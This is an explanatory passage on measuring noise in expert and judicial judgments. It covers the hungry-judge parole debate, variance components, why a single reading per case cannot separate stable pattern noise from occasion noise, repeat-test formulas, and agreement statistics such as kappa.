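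The conclusion depends on the order of cases being arbitrary. Danziger and colleagues argued that it was, because cases were heard in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived, the lawyers couldn't see the proceedings, and the judges knew nothing about the next case when they took a break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline persisted after they controlled for representation.

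Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who decides every case correctly, has a rough time limit for each session, and does not start a case that would overrun it. Favourable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left only 12 percent of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46 percent of the unfavourable ones. The judge postpones the long cases, which then open the next session and raise the rate of favourable rulings at its start. The simulated rate fell about as steeply as the real one. Every simulated prisoner would have received the same ruling at any hour, so the records can show a steep decline without any occasion noise.

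The simulation assumes that judges can roughly guess how long the next case will take. When Glöckner removed that assumption, the decline disappeared. A drop of roughly 15 percent returned when he also discarded the last 5 percent of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

The effect is suspiciously large. Glöckner calculated that a fall from 65 to 5 percent over a session corresponds to a standardised difference of 1.96, whereas a joint test of mental depletion by 23 laboratories found a difference of 0.04. The psychologist Daniël Lakens, in Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* (2017), compared the parole effect to the difference in height between young Dutch men and women. He argued that if hunger affected people that strongly, nobody would schedule surgery before lunch, and that psychologists should dismiss the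 finding. His argument is strong against hunger or fatigue as the explanation of the whole decline, but it does not exclude a smaller effect mixed with the artefacts that Glöckner describes.

Newer data from Meier and colleagues fit that reading. They analysed 804 parole rulings from the same setting on 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008, and kept the ends of sessions. The share of prisoners released fell from 60 percent to around 30 percent as a session went on. After controls, each later place in the session reduced the chance of parole by about 1.4 percentage points. Prisoners heard late in a session again had lawyers less often, but eleven other characteristics showed no such imbalance, and the decline did not depend on representation. Meier and colleagues also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming at a fixed session length.

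The original paper counted postponed decisions as refusals, and they made up almost half of all refusals. Meier and colleagues left postponements out of their main analysis and found that these also became more common later in a session, which may help explain the steeper fall reported in 2011. Two of the four authors also wrote the original paper, so this is not an independent replication, but it makes a moderate order effect more likely than either the original collapse to zero or no effect.

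*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* examines credit officers at a bank where an electronic system distributes the cases. The officers cannot influence the order, so the objection about case ordering does not apply.

### One cause at a time

Even a flawless study of this kind measures only the occasion noise caused by the factor it examines. If the newer parole figures are correct and we assume, generously, that judges decided half the cases at the 60 percent rate and half at the 30 percent rate, the overall rate is 45 percent and the variance of a yes-or-no ruling is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. The difference between early and late cases contributes 0.15² = 0.0225, or about 9 percent. The other 91 percent includes proper differences between prisoners, lasting differences between judges, and every passing influence unrelated to the time since the last break. Researchers cannot separate these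 sources using the parole records because no judge ruled twice on an unchanged case.

Averaging over raters hides some occasion noise. Suppose that on hot days half the judges in a court add a month to every sentence and the other half subtract a month. Comparing the court's average sentences on hot and cool days would show no effect, although the heat changes every judge's sentences. A researcher could find such effects by analysing each judge separately, but only for factors that someone had recorded. When a pathologist reads the same slide twice, the difference between the two readings includes the effects of passing causes that nobody has recorded or thought of.

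## Why one reading per case cannot tell the two apart

Doctor A's estimate of 6 days for Patient 3 is the sum of several parts. The overall average is 6 days. Patient 3 adds 2, because the average for this patient is 8, and A's general tendency takes off 1. A's lasting reaction to this patient takes off another 0.6, and the day on which A answered takes off the last 0.4, so 6 + 2 − 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 6. Every judgment breaks up in the same way:

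judgment = general mean + case + rater + rater-by-case + residual

In symbols, for case i, rater j and reading k:

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + Cᵢ + Rⱼ + Pᵢⱼ + Eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the mean over all cases, raters and readings. Cᵢ and Rⱼ are the distances of the case's average and the rater's average from μ. Pᵢⱼ is the rater's lasting deviation on this case, and Eᵢⱼₖ is whatever is peculiar to this reading. If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add:

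Var(Y) = Var(C) + Var(R) + Var(P) + Var(E)

Var(C) reflects real differences between cases and isn't noise. Var(R) is level noise squared, Var(P) is stable pattern noise squared, and Var(E) is occasion noise squared.

In the formula, E differs from P only in having the subscript k. If each rater reads each case once, k never changes, and the data contain only the sum of P and E. For Doctor A and Patient 3, that sum is −1.0, which could be a lasting −0.6 plus a passing −0.4, or a lasting −3 plus a passing +2. The estimate would be 6 days in both cases.

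Variances have the same problem. Bland (2005), in *How do I analyse observer variation studies?*, a guide for medical researchers, works out what a table of single readings can be expected to show. If o raters each judge the same n cases once, the table provides three measures of spread, which statisticians call mean squares:

| Spread | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Between the cases' averages | o × Var(C) + Var(P) + Var(E) |
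| Between the raters' averages | n × Var(R) + Var(P) + Var(E) |
| What is left over | Var(P) + Var(E) |

Subtracting the bottom row from the middle one and dividing by n gives level noise squared. No subtraction gives Var(P) alone, because Var(P) and Var(E) appear together in every row. Extra raters or cases change the multipliers and make the estimates more precise, but they do not separate the two variances. The shape of the leftover deviations doesn't help either, because Bland's model assumes that P and E are both normally distributed, so their sum is also normal however the variance is split between them.

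### One case, many raters

The simplest noise audit gives a single case to many raters. In *Noise in judicial decision-making* (*Criminology*, 2025), Uhl and Pickett used a Polish exam for early-career judges as such an audit. All 232 candidates received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write a sentencing judgment and justify it at length.

Andrzej Uhl told the Cambridge Institute of Criminology that he distrusted earlier studies, in which busy judges read a short invented case with nothing at stake. He called their answers "cheap talk" because researchers may mistake inattention for real inconsistency. The exam candidates' careers depended on the result, so they had good reason to concentrate, and none knew what the others were writing.

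The candidates still disagreed widely. A suspended prison sentence was chosen by 54 percent, while 30 percent chose community service, 9 percent an unsuspended prison sentence and 5 percent a fine. On these figures, two candidates drawn at random would choose different kinds of punishment about 61 percent of the time. For the same theft, some would have dropped the proceedings or imposed a fine worth six Big Macs, while others chose four months in prison or 300 hours of community service.

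This spread is the system noise for one defendant, Var(R) + Var(P) + Var(E), and one exam is not enough to separate its three parts. A candidate who sent the thief to prison may be severe with everyone or only with thieves, or may have been worn out by the sixth hour. If the candidates sat the same exam again a year later, the changes in their answers would reveal Var(E), but separating general severity from severity towards this defendant would require their judgments of other defendants.

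The same problem arises when raters judge many cases but no two raters judge the same ones. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, a study of students' marks in clinics, could estimate only a combined figure for a rater's strictness and the rater's reaction to the particular student, because each student had different raters.

### Many cases, each read once

Giving every rater the same set of cases solves that part of the problem. In a 1976 experiment that Bland uses as an example, Moertel and Hanley laid twelve solid spheres on a soft mattress, covered them with foam rubber and asked sixteen experienced oncologists to measure these model tumours as they would in their clinics. The errors grew with the size of the sphere, so Bland analysed the logarithms of the measurements. On that scale, Var(R) was 0.0179 and the leftover variance was 0.0167. Together they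 amount to a typical scatter of about 20 percent around a sphere's average measurement, and roughly half of the combined variance is level noise.

Individual oncologists' measurements illustrate the two halves. One oncologist measured all twelve spheres as smaller than they were, a difference in level. Another measured a sphere of 8.6 cm as 4 cm and one of 14.5 cm as 19 cm. Perhaps that oncologist's technique always goes wrong on large lumps under thick foam, or perhaps the oncologist made two chance errors that day. Each oncologist measured each sphere only once, so nobody can tell which, and the 0.0167 includes both kinds of error. The 1981 sentencing survey, with 208 judges and sixteen cases, had the same design, so it can't separate the two either.

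The gap can affect real decisions. Verhelst's *Generalizability Theory* (2004) describes a marking study for PISA, the international comparison of school pupils, in which four raters in each country marked 48 to 72 students' answers to fifteen reading questions. Differences in the raters' leniency, and their lasting reactions to particular students or questions, each accounted for less than 0.3 percent of the variance. The organisers therefore decided that one rater would be enough for the other students' answers. Verhelst warns that this doesn't prove close agreement, because the raters may still have differed in unsystematic ways. Any such differences are part of the residual, which was 3 to 8 percent of the variance in the countries listed and which the study could not divide further.

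### Many cases, each read twice

An invented example shows what a second reading adds. Doctors F, G and H each estimate the hospital stays of three patients, and the doctors' average estimates are the same, so there is no level noise. The table gives each estimate's deviation, in days, from the patient's average. The doctors' first estimates are the same in two imaginary worlds, and in each world they judge the same patients again after forgetting their answers.

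| Deviations for Patients 1, 2 and 3 | First pass, both worlds | Second pass, World A | Second pass, World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor F | +1, 0, −1 | +1, 0, −1 | 0, +1, −1 |
| Doctor G | −1, +1, 0 | −1, +1, 0 | +1, −1, 0 |
| Doctor H | 0, −1, +1 | 0, −1, +1 | −1, 0, +1 |

The squared deviations in the first pass add up to 6. The deviations in every row and column must sum to zero, so only four of the nine can vary freely, and the pattern variance is 6 / 4 = 1.5. Dividing by four estimates the variance among the wider group of raters and cases that the nine judgments represent, whereas dividing by nine, as in the earlier table of hospital stays, describes only the nine judgments. The squared deviations in both second passes also add up to 6, so the pattern variance is 1.5 in every pass of both worlds, and a researcher who saw only one pass could not tell which world it came from.

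The differences between passes distinguish the two worlds. Occasion variance is half the sum of the squared differences, divided by the same four degrees of freedom. The sum is halved because each difference contains the passing errors of both readings. In World A, every difference is zero, so the occasion variance is zero and all 1.5 of the pattern variance is stable. In World B, the differences are +1, −1 and 0 for Doctor F, −2, +2 and 0 for Doctor G, and +1, −1 and 0 for Doctor H. Their squares add up to 12, half of that is 6, and 6 / 4 = 1.5, so occasion variance accounts for all of the pattern variance.

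The two worlds call for different remedies. In World A, Doctor F has a lasting view that Patient 1 will stay longer than colleagues expect, and the hospital can ask why. A second estimate from F would be a waste of time. In World B, F has no such view, but averaging each doctor's two estimates would cut the pattern variance from 1.5 to 0.75.

### Twenty-eight patients and three observers

Nine judgments are far too few for a reliable estimate. Bland's University of York lecture notes, *Observer variation*, include a full set of real readings, in which three observers each measured the pupils of 28 patients three times. Bland calls the rater-by-case interaction "heterogeneity".

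| Source | Bland's term | Variance (mm²) | Share of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Observer | 0.016 | 7% |
| Stable pattern noise | Heterogeneity | 0.073 | 31% |
| Occasion noise | Measurement error | 0.145 | 62% |

The notes list every reading, so keeping only each observer's first reading of each patient shows what a study with one reading per patient would have found. After removing the observers' differences in level, the remaining variance is 0.220. This is almost exactly the 0.218 that the full data give for heterogeneity (0.073) plus error (0.145). But the same 0.220 could come from observers who never contradict themselves or from observers who have no lasting differences over particular patients.

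These figures are approximate. Bland points out that the errors were smaller for larger pupils, whereas the model assumes that they are the same size throughout. The patient's pupil may also have changed a little between readings, in which case some of the 0.145 comes from the eye rather than the observer.

Verhelst describes the same complication in a music competition. If each musician plays a piece once in front of the whole jury, a bad performance lowers all the scores, and the jury seems to agree. If the musician plays separately for each juror, the mistakes vary between performances, which makes the jurors' scores differ more. A researcher who wants to measure a juror's occasion noise should therefore play the juror the same recording twice, since a second live performance would add the musician's own variation.

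Repeat readings separate some sources of variation but can leave others mixed together. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* collected ratings over three interviews, so it could estimate how much each rater's general tendency and each person's average changed between interviews. Those changes accounted for less than 5 percent of the variance. The large residual still combined momentary error with shifts that affected one rater's view of one person at one interview. Separating them would have required each rater to answer twice within an interview.

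### The problem of one

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues developed a general theory of these designs, called generalizability theory, in articles in the 1960s and a 1972 book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. In their theory, a score depends on conditions such as the marker, the questions and the day. Each kind of condition is called a facet. Researchers first run a study that varies the facets and estimate a variance component for each facet and for their interactions. They then use the results to work out how dependable other designs would be.

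Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls the trouble caused by a facet with only one condition "the problem of one". Suppose that students each write one essay on a set topic and two raters mark it. The marks may agree very well, and the examiners may conclude that the test is reliable. But the marks reflect both a student's general writing ability and how well the topic happened to suit that student, so the agreement overstates how well the marks would predict performance on another topic. Repeating the study with a new topic and averaging the two results doesn't help, because each study still mixes ability with topic fit. In Brennan's terms, confounding is structural and persists however large the sample.

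A noise audit with single readings samples only one occasion for each judge and case, so it confounds stable pattern noise with occasion noise. Interviewing 20,000 judges once each, instead of 208, would have estimated the total pattern noise very precisely without showing how much of it was stable. Brennan adds that people often neglect or fail to notice this kind of confounding.

Having only one reading per case also limits prediction. Verhelst observes that predicting how people's test scores would correlate with their scores on an independent repetition of the test requires knowing the interaction and the error separately. The usual substitute, Cronbach's alpha, is exact only if the interaction is zero. The same applies to raters, so a single reading can't show how often experts would agree with themselves.

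### Modelling each rater's policy

Repeating cases is expensive, and experts may recognise them, so researchers have looked for substitutes. The most developed is an equation that describes a rater's judgment policy. It belongs to the lens model, named for psychologist Egon Brunswik's idea that a person sees the world only through imperfect clues. Doherty and colleagues suggest estimating occasion noise as 1 − R², where R is the correlation between the rater's judgments and the equation's predictions.

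This estimate can be far too high because the equation also misses some consistent reactions. Suppose a rater's judgments of the same cases on two occasions correlate at 0.8, so 80 percent of the variance recurs, and the equation's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the judgments and so account for 36 percent. Under the shortcut, the other 64 percent counts as occasion noise, but the true figure is 20 percent.

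The full lens model allows for this. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* lists "unmodeled knowledge" among its components, meaning the correlation between the part of the clinician's judgments that an equation fails to predict and the part of the patients' outcomes that a similar equation fails to predict. If the correlation is above zero, the clinician is picking up something real that the list of features omits. A correlation of zero would not prove that the unpredicted part of the judgments is noise, because a clinician can also react consistently to something irrelevant. Doherty and colleagues leave this term out of their equations because it is usually small, but even then, much of the unpredicted part could still be the clinician's own consistent reactions.

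In *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time*, 33 undergraduates rated how acceptable it would be to build each of 50 hypothetical public utility plants, then rated them again two weeks later. Regression models fitted to their ratings gave predictions that were, on average, more repeatable than the ratings themselves. The researchers could establish this only because the students rated the same plants twice.

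Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, applied a policy model on a much larger scale, to 239,521 ratings of biomedical papers by 12,649 experts on H1 Connect. The experts rated each paper as good, very good or exceptional and could also tag it, for example as a new finding or as controversial. Ward and colleagues condensed the tags into six factors and let the weights differ between experts. They attributed 49.5 percent of the variance to differences in these weights and only 7 percent to the papers and their journals. When they shuffled the factor scores among the ratings, the share for the weights fell to 0.6 percent, so the link between tags and ratings is real.

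A share that large is hard to accept because the paper's full model explains 42 percent of the variance, and a simpler model without the individual weights explains 40 percent. The most likely reason for its size is that the calculation added up the variances of the weights without allowing for how little the factors themselves vary.

Even a corrected figure would not measure stable pattern noise alone. The experts chose the tags themselves, and an expert in an enthusiastic mood might have added both a tag and a star. The model has no term for the occasion, so its residual mixes passing influences with any lasting reaction to something the tags don't describe. Unlike respondents to a survey completed in a single interview, experts can rate papers on many different days, and a weighting that holds across those days is more likely to be lasting.

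### Near-duplicates and the assumption of stability

Researchers could also look for pairs of cases that are almost the same. Uhl doubts that this works with real crimes, because no two are identical, and he argues that even advanced statistical models can't distinguish fine differences between cases from genuine noise. The variance model shows how far the method goes. When one rater judges two similar cases, the rater's level cancels out, and the difference between the judgments is

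(C − C′) + (P − P′) + (E − E′)

where the dashes mark the second case. If many raters judge both cases, their average difference estimates C − C′, and the researcher can subtract it. Each rater's own reaction to whatever distinguishes the cases, P − P′, remains. If two burglary files are identical except that one offender has a young child, a judge who always goes easier on parents will look inconsistent. On average, then, half the squared difference sets an upper limit on the occasion variance, provided that the rater doesn't simply copy the first answer. The limit becomes tighter as the cases become more alike, and it is exact when they are the same case.

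The University of York notes describe a disguised repeat test, a British Hypertension Society training film in which viewers watch a pressure gauge while listening to the sounds a doctor hears when taking blood pressure. Each recording appears twice, but viewers aren't told and don't notice. According to the notes, such recordings may not contain every source of variation that arises with a living patient.

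The easiest substitute for repeat readings is to assume that experts are stable, as Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein did with the sentencing survey. The total pattern variance is an upper limit on both stable pattern noise and occasion noise, and this assumption assigns all of it to stable pattern noise. For the first readings of the 28 patients' pupils, it would put the variance of stable pattern noise at 0.220, three times the 0.073 estimated from the repeated readings. There is also no standard ratio to take from other fields. Stable pattern noise made up a third of the pattern variance in the pupil measurements, but between 53 and 61 percent of it in Hönekopp's ratings of faces.

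Brennan's remedy is a small auxiliary study that varies the missing facet. Even if it includes fewer people than the main study and has other limitations, it will help to separate the mixed components, at least approximately. The lens-model researchers sometimes did this. In a 1978 study of faculty pay that Doherty and colleagues describe, 42 academics assigned ranks and salaries to 175 anonymous profiles, and the investigators repeated 25 of them to check reliability. If the interviewers in 1979 had gone back to a few dozen of the 208 judges with the same sixteen cases, *Noise* could have used an estimate of the judges' stability instead of an assumption.

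## What a repeat test measures and the limits it sets

When a rater judges the same case twice, every lasting term in the variance model drops out of the difference between the two judgments, and only the passing errors remain:

first judgment − second judgment = E₁ − E₂

Each judgment brings its own independent error, so the average square of this difference is twice the occasion variance. A repeat test therefore splits pattern noise into its two parts:

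occasion noise² = average of (first judgment − second judgment)² / 2

stable pattern noise² = pattern noise² − occasion noise²

The statisticians Martin Bland and Doug Altman give the first formula in one of their *Statistics Notes* for doctors (1996). It can be applied to the cholesterol levels of ten people in Gwet's *Intrarater Reliability* (2008), which treats the data as if one laboratory had measured each person twice. The two readings differ by 3, 8, 4, 14, 7, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 2 milligrams per decilitre. The squares of these differences add up to 365 and average 36.5. Half of that average is 18.25, and its square root, about 4.3 milligrams per decilitre, is the laboratory's occasion noise.

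### The sentencing survey with an invented retest

Kahneman and his co-authors put pattern noise in the 1981 sentencing survey at about 2.4 years, a variance of 5.8. Without a repeat test, occasion noise could account for any share of that, from none to all, and the rest would be stable pattern noise.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the interviewers had asked the judges to sentence the same sixteen offenders again. If the squared difference between a judge's two sentences for the same offender averaged 4, the occasion variance would be 2.0 and the occasion noise about 1.4 years. Occasion noise would then account for about a third of the pattern variance of 5.8, leaving 3.8 for the stable part. A judge's two sentences for the same offender would typically differ by 1.6 years, yet removing all of that inconsistency would reduce pattern noise only from 2.4 years to 1.95.

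The result depends on the pattern variance from which the 2.0 is subtracted. The figures recalculated from the 1981 table give a pattern variance of about 11, so the same retest would leave a stable variance of about 9, or a standard deviation of about 3 years.

### Shifts that affect a whole session

The subtraction assumes that passing errors are independent from one case to the next, but a mood shifts all of a doctor's estimates together. The three doctors who had no lasting differences were optimistic (A), normal (B) and gloomy (C) on the day of the study. If A is normal, B is gloomy and C is optimistic a month later, all of A's and B's estimates rise by a day and all of C's fall by two. Half the mean squared difference between the two months is then (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 / 2 = 1.0. Pattern noise is zero in both months, so the subtraction gives a stable pattern variance of 0 − 1 = −1.

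The remedy is to calculate each rater's average change first. Half the mean square of these average changes estimates the session variance, plus a little momentary variance that shrinks as the number of cases grows. Subtracting this estimate from the apparent level noise leaves the lasting level noise. In the example, the estimate is 1.0. The variance among the doctors' averages is also 1.0 in each month, if the sum of squares is divided by two to estimate the variance in a wider group of doctors, so the lasting level noise correctly comes out as zero. Half the variance of the changes around each rater's own average estimates the momentary variance, which is then subtracted from the pattern variance.

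Drift also shifts readings from one occasion to the next, and the plain formula counts that shift as occasion noise. In *The effect of sample size and bias on the reliability of estimates*, Springate simulated repeated measurements of a skull length of about 65 mm with a random error of 0.5 mm. When the second set of readings was 1 percent larger than the first, the plain formula overestimated the random error by 34 percent. The formula that first removes the average change overestimated it by 4 percent.

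### When every rater reads every case several times

The variance model does these subtractions all at once. If o raters each read n cases m times, the table of spreads has one more row than the table for single readings, and that row contains only the occasion variance. *How do I analyse observer variation studies?* works through an extract from an ultrasound study, in which four observers each measured the abdomens of three fetuses three times.

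| Spread | Expected value | Ultrasound data (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Between the cases' averages | mo × Var(C) + m × Var(P) + Var(E) | 39.97 |
| Between the raters' averages | mn × Var(R) + m × Var(P) + Var(E) | 1.303 |
| Rater-by-case | m × Var(P) + Var(E) | 0.456 |
| Between one rater's readings of a case | Var(E) | 0.160 |

The occasion variance is 0.160. The stable pattern variance is (0.456 − 0.160) / 3 = 0.099, and the level variance is (1.303 − 0.456) / 9 = 0.094. System noise squared is the sum, 0.353, of which occasion noise contributes 45 percent, stable pattern noise 28 percent and level noise 27 percent. These figures are rough, since four observers are too few to show reliably how much observers in general differ.

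Subtractions of this kind can give a negative estimate of variance, although a true variance cannot be negative. Bland advises setting the estimate to zero. That is reasonable if it is slightly negative, but a large negative estimate suggests that something other than passing noise changed between the readings.

When investigators average each rater's m readings before comparing raters, they divide the occasion variance, Var(E), by m but leave the variance from the rater's lasting reactions, Var(P), unchanged. Bland makes this point for measuring instruments in *Correction to section "Measuring agreement using repeated measurements" in Bland and Altman*. The pattern variance of the averages is Var(P) + Var(E) / m, so estimating Var(P) requires subtracting only Var(E) / m.

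### The ceiling on agreement between two raters

An inconsistent rater can't agree closely with anyone. To see how much this limits agreement, let r_aa be the correlation between rater a's first and second judgments of a set of cases, r_bb the same for rater b, and r_ab the correlation between a's judgments and b's.

Each judgment is the rater's long-run average for the case plus a passing error. Rater a's two judgments of a case have only the long-run average in common, so r_aa is the share of a's variance that comes from long-run averages. The passing errors of two different raters are unrelated, so whatever correlation exists between a and b also comes from their long-run averages. If ρ is the correlation between those averages, then

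r_ab = ρ × √(r_aa × r_bb)

No correlation can exceed 1, and therefore

r_ab ≤ √(r_aa × r_bb)

If rater a's self-correlation is 0.81 and rater b's is 0.64, the ceiling on their correlation with each other is √0.81 × √0.64 = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If they correlate at 0.54, their long-run views correlate at 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75. Training that made those views correlate perfectly would raise the raters' correlation only to 0.72, unless it also made each rater more consistent.

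An expert can agree with a colleague better than with their own earlier answers, because the ceiling on the correlation between two experts depends on both of their self-correlations. If expert A's self-correlation is 0.5 and expert B's is 0.98, the two can correlate at up to 0.7. B's answers stay close to B's long-run views, which A may share, while A's second answer is as noisy as A's first.

The formula depends on four assumptions:

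- A rater's passing errors on the two readings are unrelated, which fails if the rater remembers the first answer.
- The two raters' passing errors are unrelated to each other. If both judge on the same hot afternoon, and heat makes them harsher on the same cases, r_ab can exceed the ceiling.
- Each rater's long-run views stay the same between readings.
- All the correlations refer to the same kind of cases, since a more varied set raises every one of them.

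Charles Spearman first used this equation to work out ρ from the other three correlations, and psychologists call the result a correction for attenuation. The correction is exact only for a very large number of cases. In a simulation described in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. An observed correlation slightly above the ceiling therefore does not prove that an assumption has failed.

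Cohen (2017), in *Estimating the Intra-Rater Reliability of Essay Raters*, turned the equation round to avoid repeat readings altogether. Essay markers rarely mark the same essay twice: Cohen cites a review of 75 studies of marking, of which only 7 reported how consistent the markers were with themselves. If all markers share one idea of a good essay, ρ is 1, and the correlations among three markers are enough to work out the self-correlation of each:

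r₁₁ = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

But this assumes that there is no stable pattern noise, and a repeat test is meant to find out whether there is any. If three markers all correlate with one another at 0.6, the formula gives each a self-correlation of 0.6. If their ideas of a good essay correlate at only 0.8, each marker's true self-correlation is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and if their ideas correlate at 0.6, each marker is perfectly self-consistent. Cohen acknowledges that the estimate is conservative when markers' ideas differ. It is therefore a lower limit on self-consistency and an upper limit on occasion noise.

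### Yes-or-no answers and other categories

Many experts answer in categories, such as "benign" or "malignant", which can't be subtracted from one another. The same reasoning still works if each rater has a certain probability of giving each answer to a case. Suppose that in fresh readings of one scan, radiologist L would report a shadow 70 percent of the time and radiologist M 20 percent of the time. Two readings by L conflict with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and two by M with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, for an average of 0.37. L and M conflict with each other when exactly one of them reports the shadow, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

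The gap between 0.62 and 0.37 is 0.25, the square of the difference between 0.7 and 0.2. This is true of any two probabilities p and q:

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The general rule covers any number of raters and answers. Let p_k be a rater's probability of giving answer k to a case. Two raters drawn at random from a large group both give answer k with a probability equal to the square of the group's average p_k. One rater drawn at random gives answer k twice with a probability equal to the average of the squares. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance of p_k. Adding up over all the answers gives

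disagreement between raters − disagreement with oneself = sum over answers of the variance of p_k across raters

With only two answers, the variances of "yes" and "no" are equal, so the gap is twice the variance of the probability of "yes".

Because a variance is never negative, raters on average agree with themselves at least as often as they agree with one another. If the candidates in the Polish exam for early-career judges sat it again with no memory of the first attempt, anywhere from zero to about 61 percent of them could switch to a different kind of punishment. The upper limit is the rate at which two candidates disagree.

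Self-agreement is at least as high as agreement with others only on average, so an individual can be an exception, as with correlations. A radiologist who reports a shadow in 70 percent of readings agrees with herself 58 percent of the time, but agrees 70 percent of the time with a colleague who always reports it. If a whole group's self-agreement is clearly below its agreement with others, the two figures probably come from different cases or conditions.

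The two rates also give the share of the noise that is passing. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance among raters' answers to a case is half the disagreement between raters, and the part due to occasions is half the disagreement with oneself. Hence

occasion share of system noise = disagreement with oneself / disagreement between raters

For L and M, this is 0.37 / 0.62, or about 60 percent. The numerical version of the formula, which uses mean squared differences instead of disagreement rates, gave 45 percent for the ultrasound scans. In both versions the denominator includes level noise, such as the disagreement that arises because some raters say "yes" more often than others across all cases. An investigator must remove level noise to find the share of pattern noise that is temporary.

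Biostatisticians have derived the same ratio in a different way. Gao (2010), in *Assessing Observer Agreement for Categorical Observations*, calls it a coefficient of individual agreement. A value near 1 means that replacing one observer with another adds almost nothing to the variation among each observer's own repeat readings, and Gao suggests 0.8 as the minimum for acceptable agreement. But two radiologists who both decided by coin toss would also score 1, so Gao advises investigators to check that observers agree well enough with themselves before interpreting the ratio.

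### Why borderline cases produce most of the reversals

A rater's probability of saying "yes" often depends on a threshold, as it did for the fingerprint examiner whose impression of a print varied a little from day to day. If that variation is normally distributed, how often the examiner reverses a decision depends on how many standard deviations lie between their average impression of the print and the threshold.

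| Distance from threshold | Probability of the usual answer | Two readings conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | 84% | 27% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

If 80 of the 100 prints in a test lie 3 standard deviations from the threshold and the other 20 lie half a standard deviation from it, an examiner would reverse about 9 decisions on a repeat reading. With the proportions swapped, the same examiner would reverse about 34. A reversal rate therefore does not carry over to a set with a different proportion of hard cases.

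*Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* compares one set of repeat readings against two cut-offs. Pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1, which helps doctors decide whether to give immunotherapy. Each pathologist scored the same fifteen samples on two days, giving 4,441 pairs of scores. The two scores fell on opposite sides of a 1 percent cut-off in 4.1 percent of pairs, and of a 50 percent cut-off in 8.6 percent. The pathologists and samples were the same for both cut-offs, so the difference must come from how many samples lay near each cut-off and how unsteady the estimates were there. Estimates are probably steadier near 1 percent, where there is less room to vary. The 4,441 pairs came from only fifteen samples, so moving one or two samples closer to a cut-off could change the comparison.

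Case mix also affects the occasion share. Suppose two examiners have equally unsteady impressions, and their thresholds are one standard deviation apart. For a print midway between the thresholds, each examiner conflicts with himself in 43 percent of pairs of readings and with the other in 57 percent, so the occasion share is 74 percent. For a print 2 standard deviations above the midpoint, the rates are 6.9 and 7.2 percent, and the share rises to 95 percent. If the examiners instead reported how far each impression was above or below their own threshold, the share would be 67 percent for both prints. Yes-or-no answers thus make disagreement look more like occasion noise than the underlying judgments would, especially where nearly all answers agree.

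### Percent agreement, kappa, correlations and differences

Researchers report repeat tests in at least four ways, and each number responds to something besides noise.

| Statistic | What it measures | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of cases that get the same answer twice | Rises when cases are clearer or one answer dominates |
| Kappa | Share of the disagreement expected by chance that did not occur | Usually falls when one answer becomes rare |
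| Intraclass correlation | Share of variance that comes from lasting differences between cases | Rises when the cases differ more |
| Standard deviation of the differences | Typical gap between two readings, in the units of the judgment | Rises with the size of the quantity, if larger quantities are harder to judge |

Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find it easier to understand in terms of disagreement. In their example, two obstetricians each classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal and disagree on 15 percent. Two people who answered "abnormal" as often as these obstetricians did, but at random, would disagree on 48 percent. The observed disagreement is 0.31 times the chance disagreement, so kappa is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69.

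Percent agreement and kappa can diverge sharply. Gao compares two invented sets of 100 cases, each classified by two observers:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 80 | 40 |
| Both say no | 0 | 40 |
| They differ | 20 (10 each way) | 20 (18 one way, 2 the other) |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 49% |
| Kappa | −0.11 | 0.61 |

Gao treats this as a defect of kappa, and it is one for anyone who wants to know how often two answers match. But in the first set, whenever one observer said "no", the other said "yes", and kappa reflects this while percent agreement doesn't show it. Either the observers can't tell the "no" cases apart from the rest, or the set contains hardly any, and kappa can't show which. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend calculating agreement separately for each answer, which here gives 89 percent for "yes" and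 zero for "no".

The PD-L1 scores show the opposite effect. The reversal rate at the 50 percent cut-off was twice the rate at the 1 percent cut-off, but kappa was nearly the same (0.83 against 0.87). The higher cut-off divided the samples almost evenly, which lowered chance agreement, so the same rate of observed agreement produced a higher kappa.

The choice of kappa matters less in a repeat test than in a comparison between people. The common version allows the two sets of answers to contain different proportions of "yes", as they might if two raters had different styles. Another version, which Vanbelle and colleagues call the intraclass kappa, assumes equal proportions, as there should be when both sets come from one unchanged rater. The two versions therefore give similar values in a repeat test without drift.

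Many published studies give only kappas. If self-agreement and agreement between raters come from the same cases, and all the raters say "yes" about equally often, the chance terms cancel and the kappas give the occasion share directly:

occasion share ≈ (1 − kappa for self-agreement) / (1 − kappa for agreement between raters)

For example, a kappa of 0.8 within readers and 0.6 between readers would mean that about half of the system noise is occasion noise. When both kappas are above 0.9, rounding alone can change this estimate a great deal.

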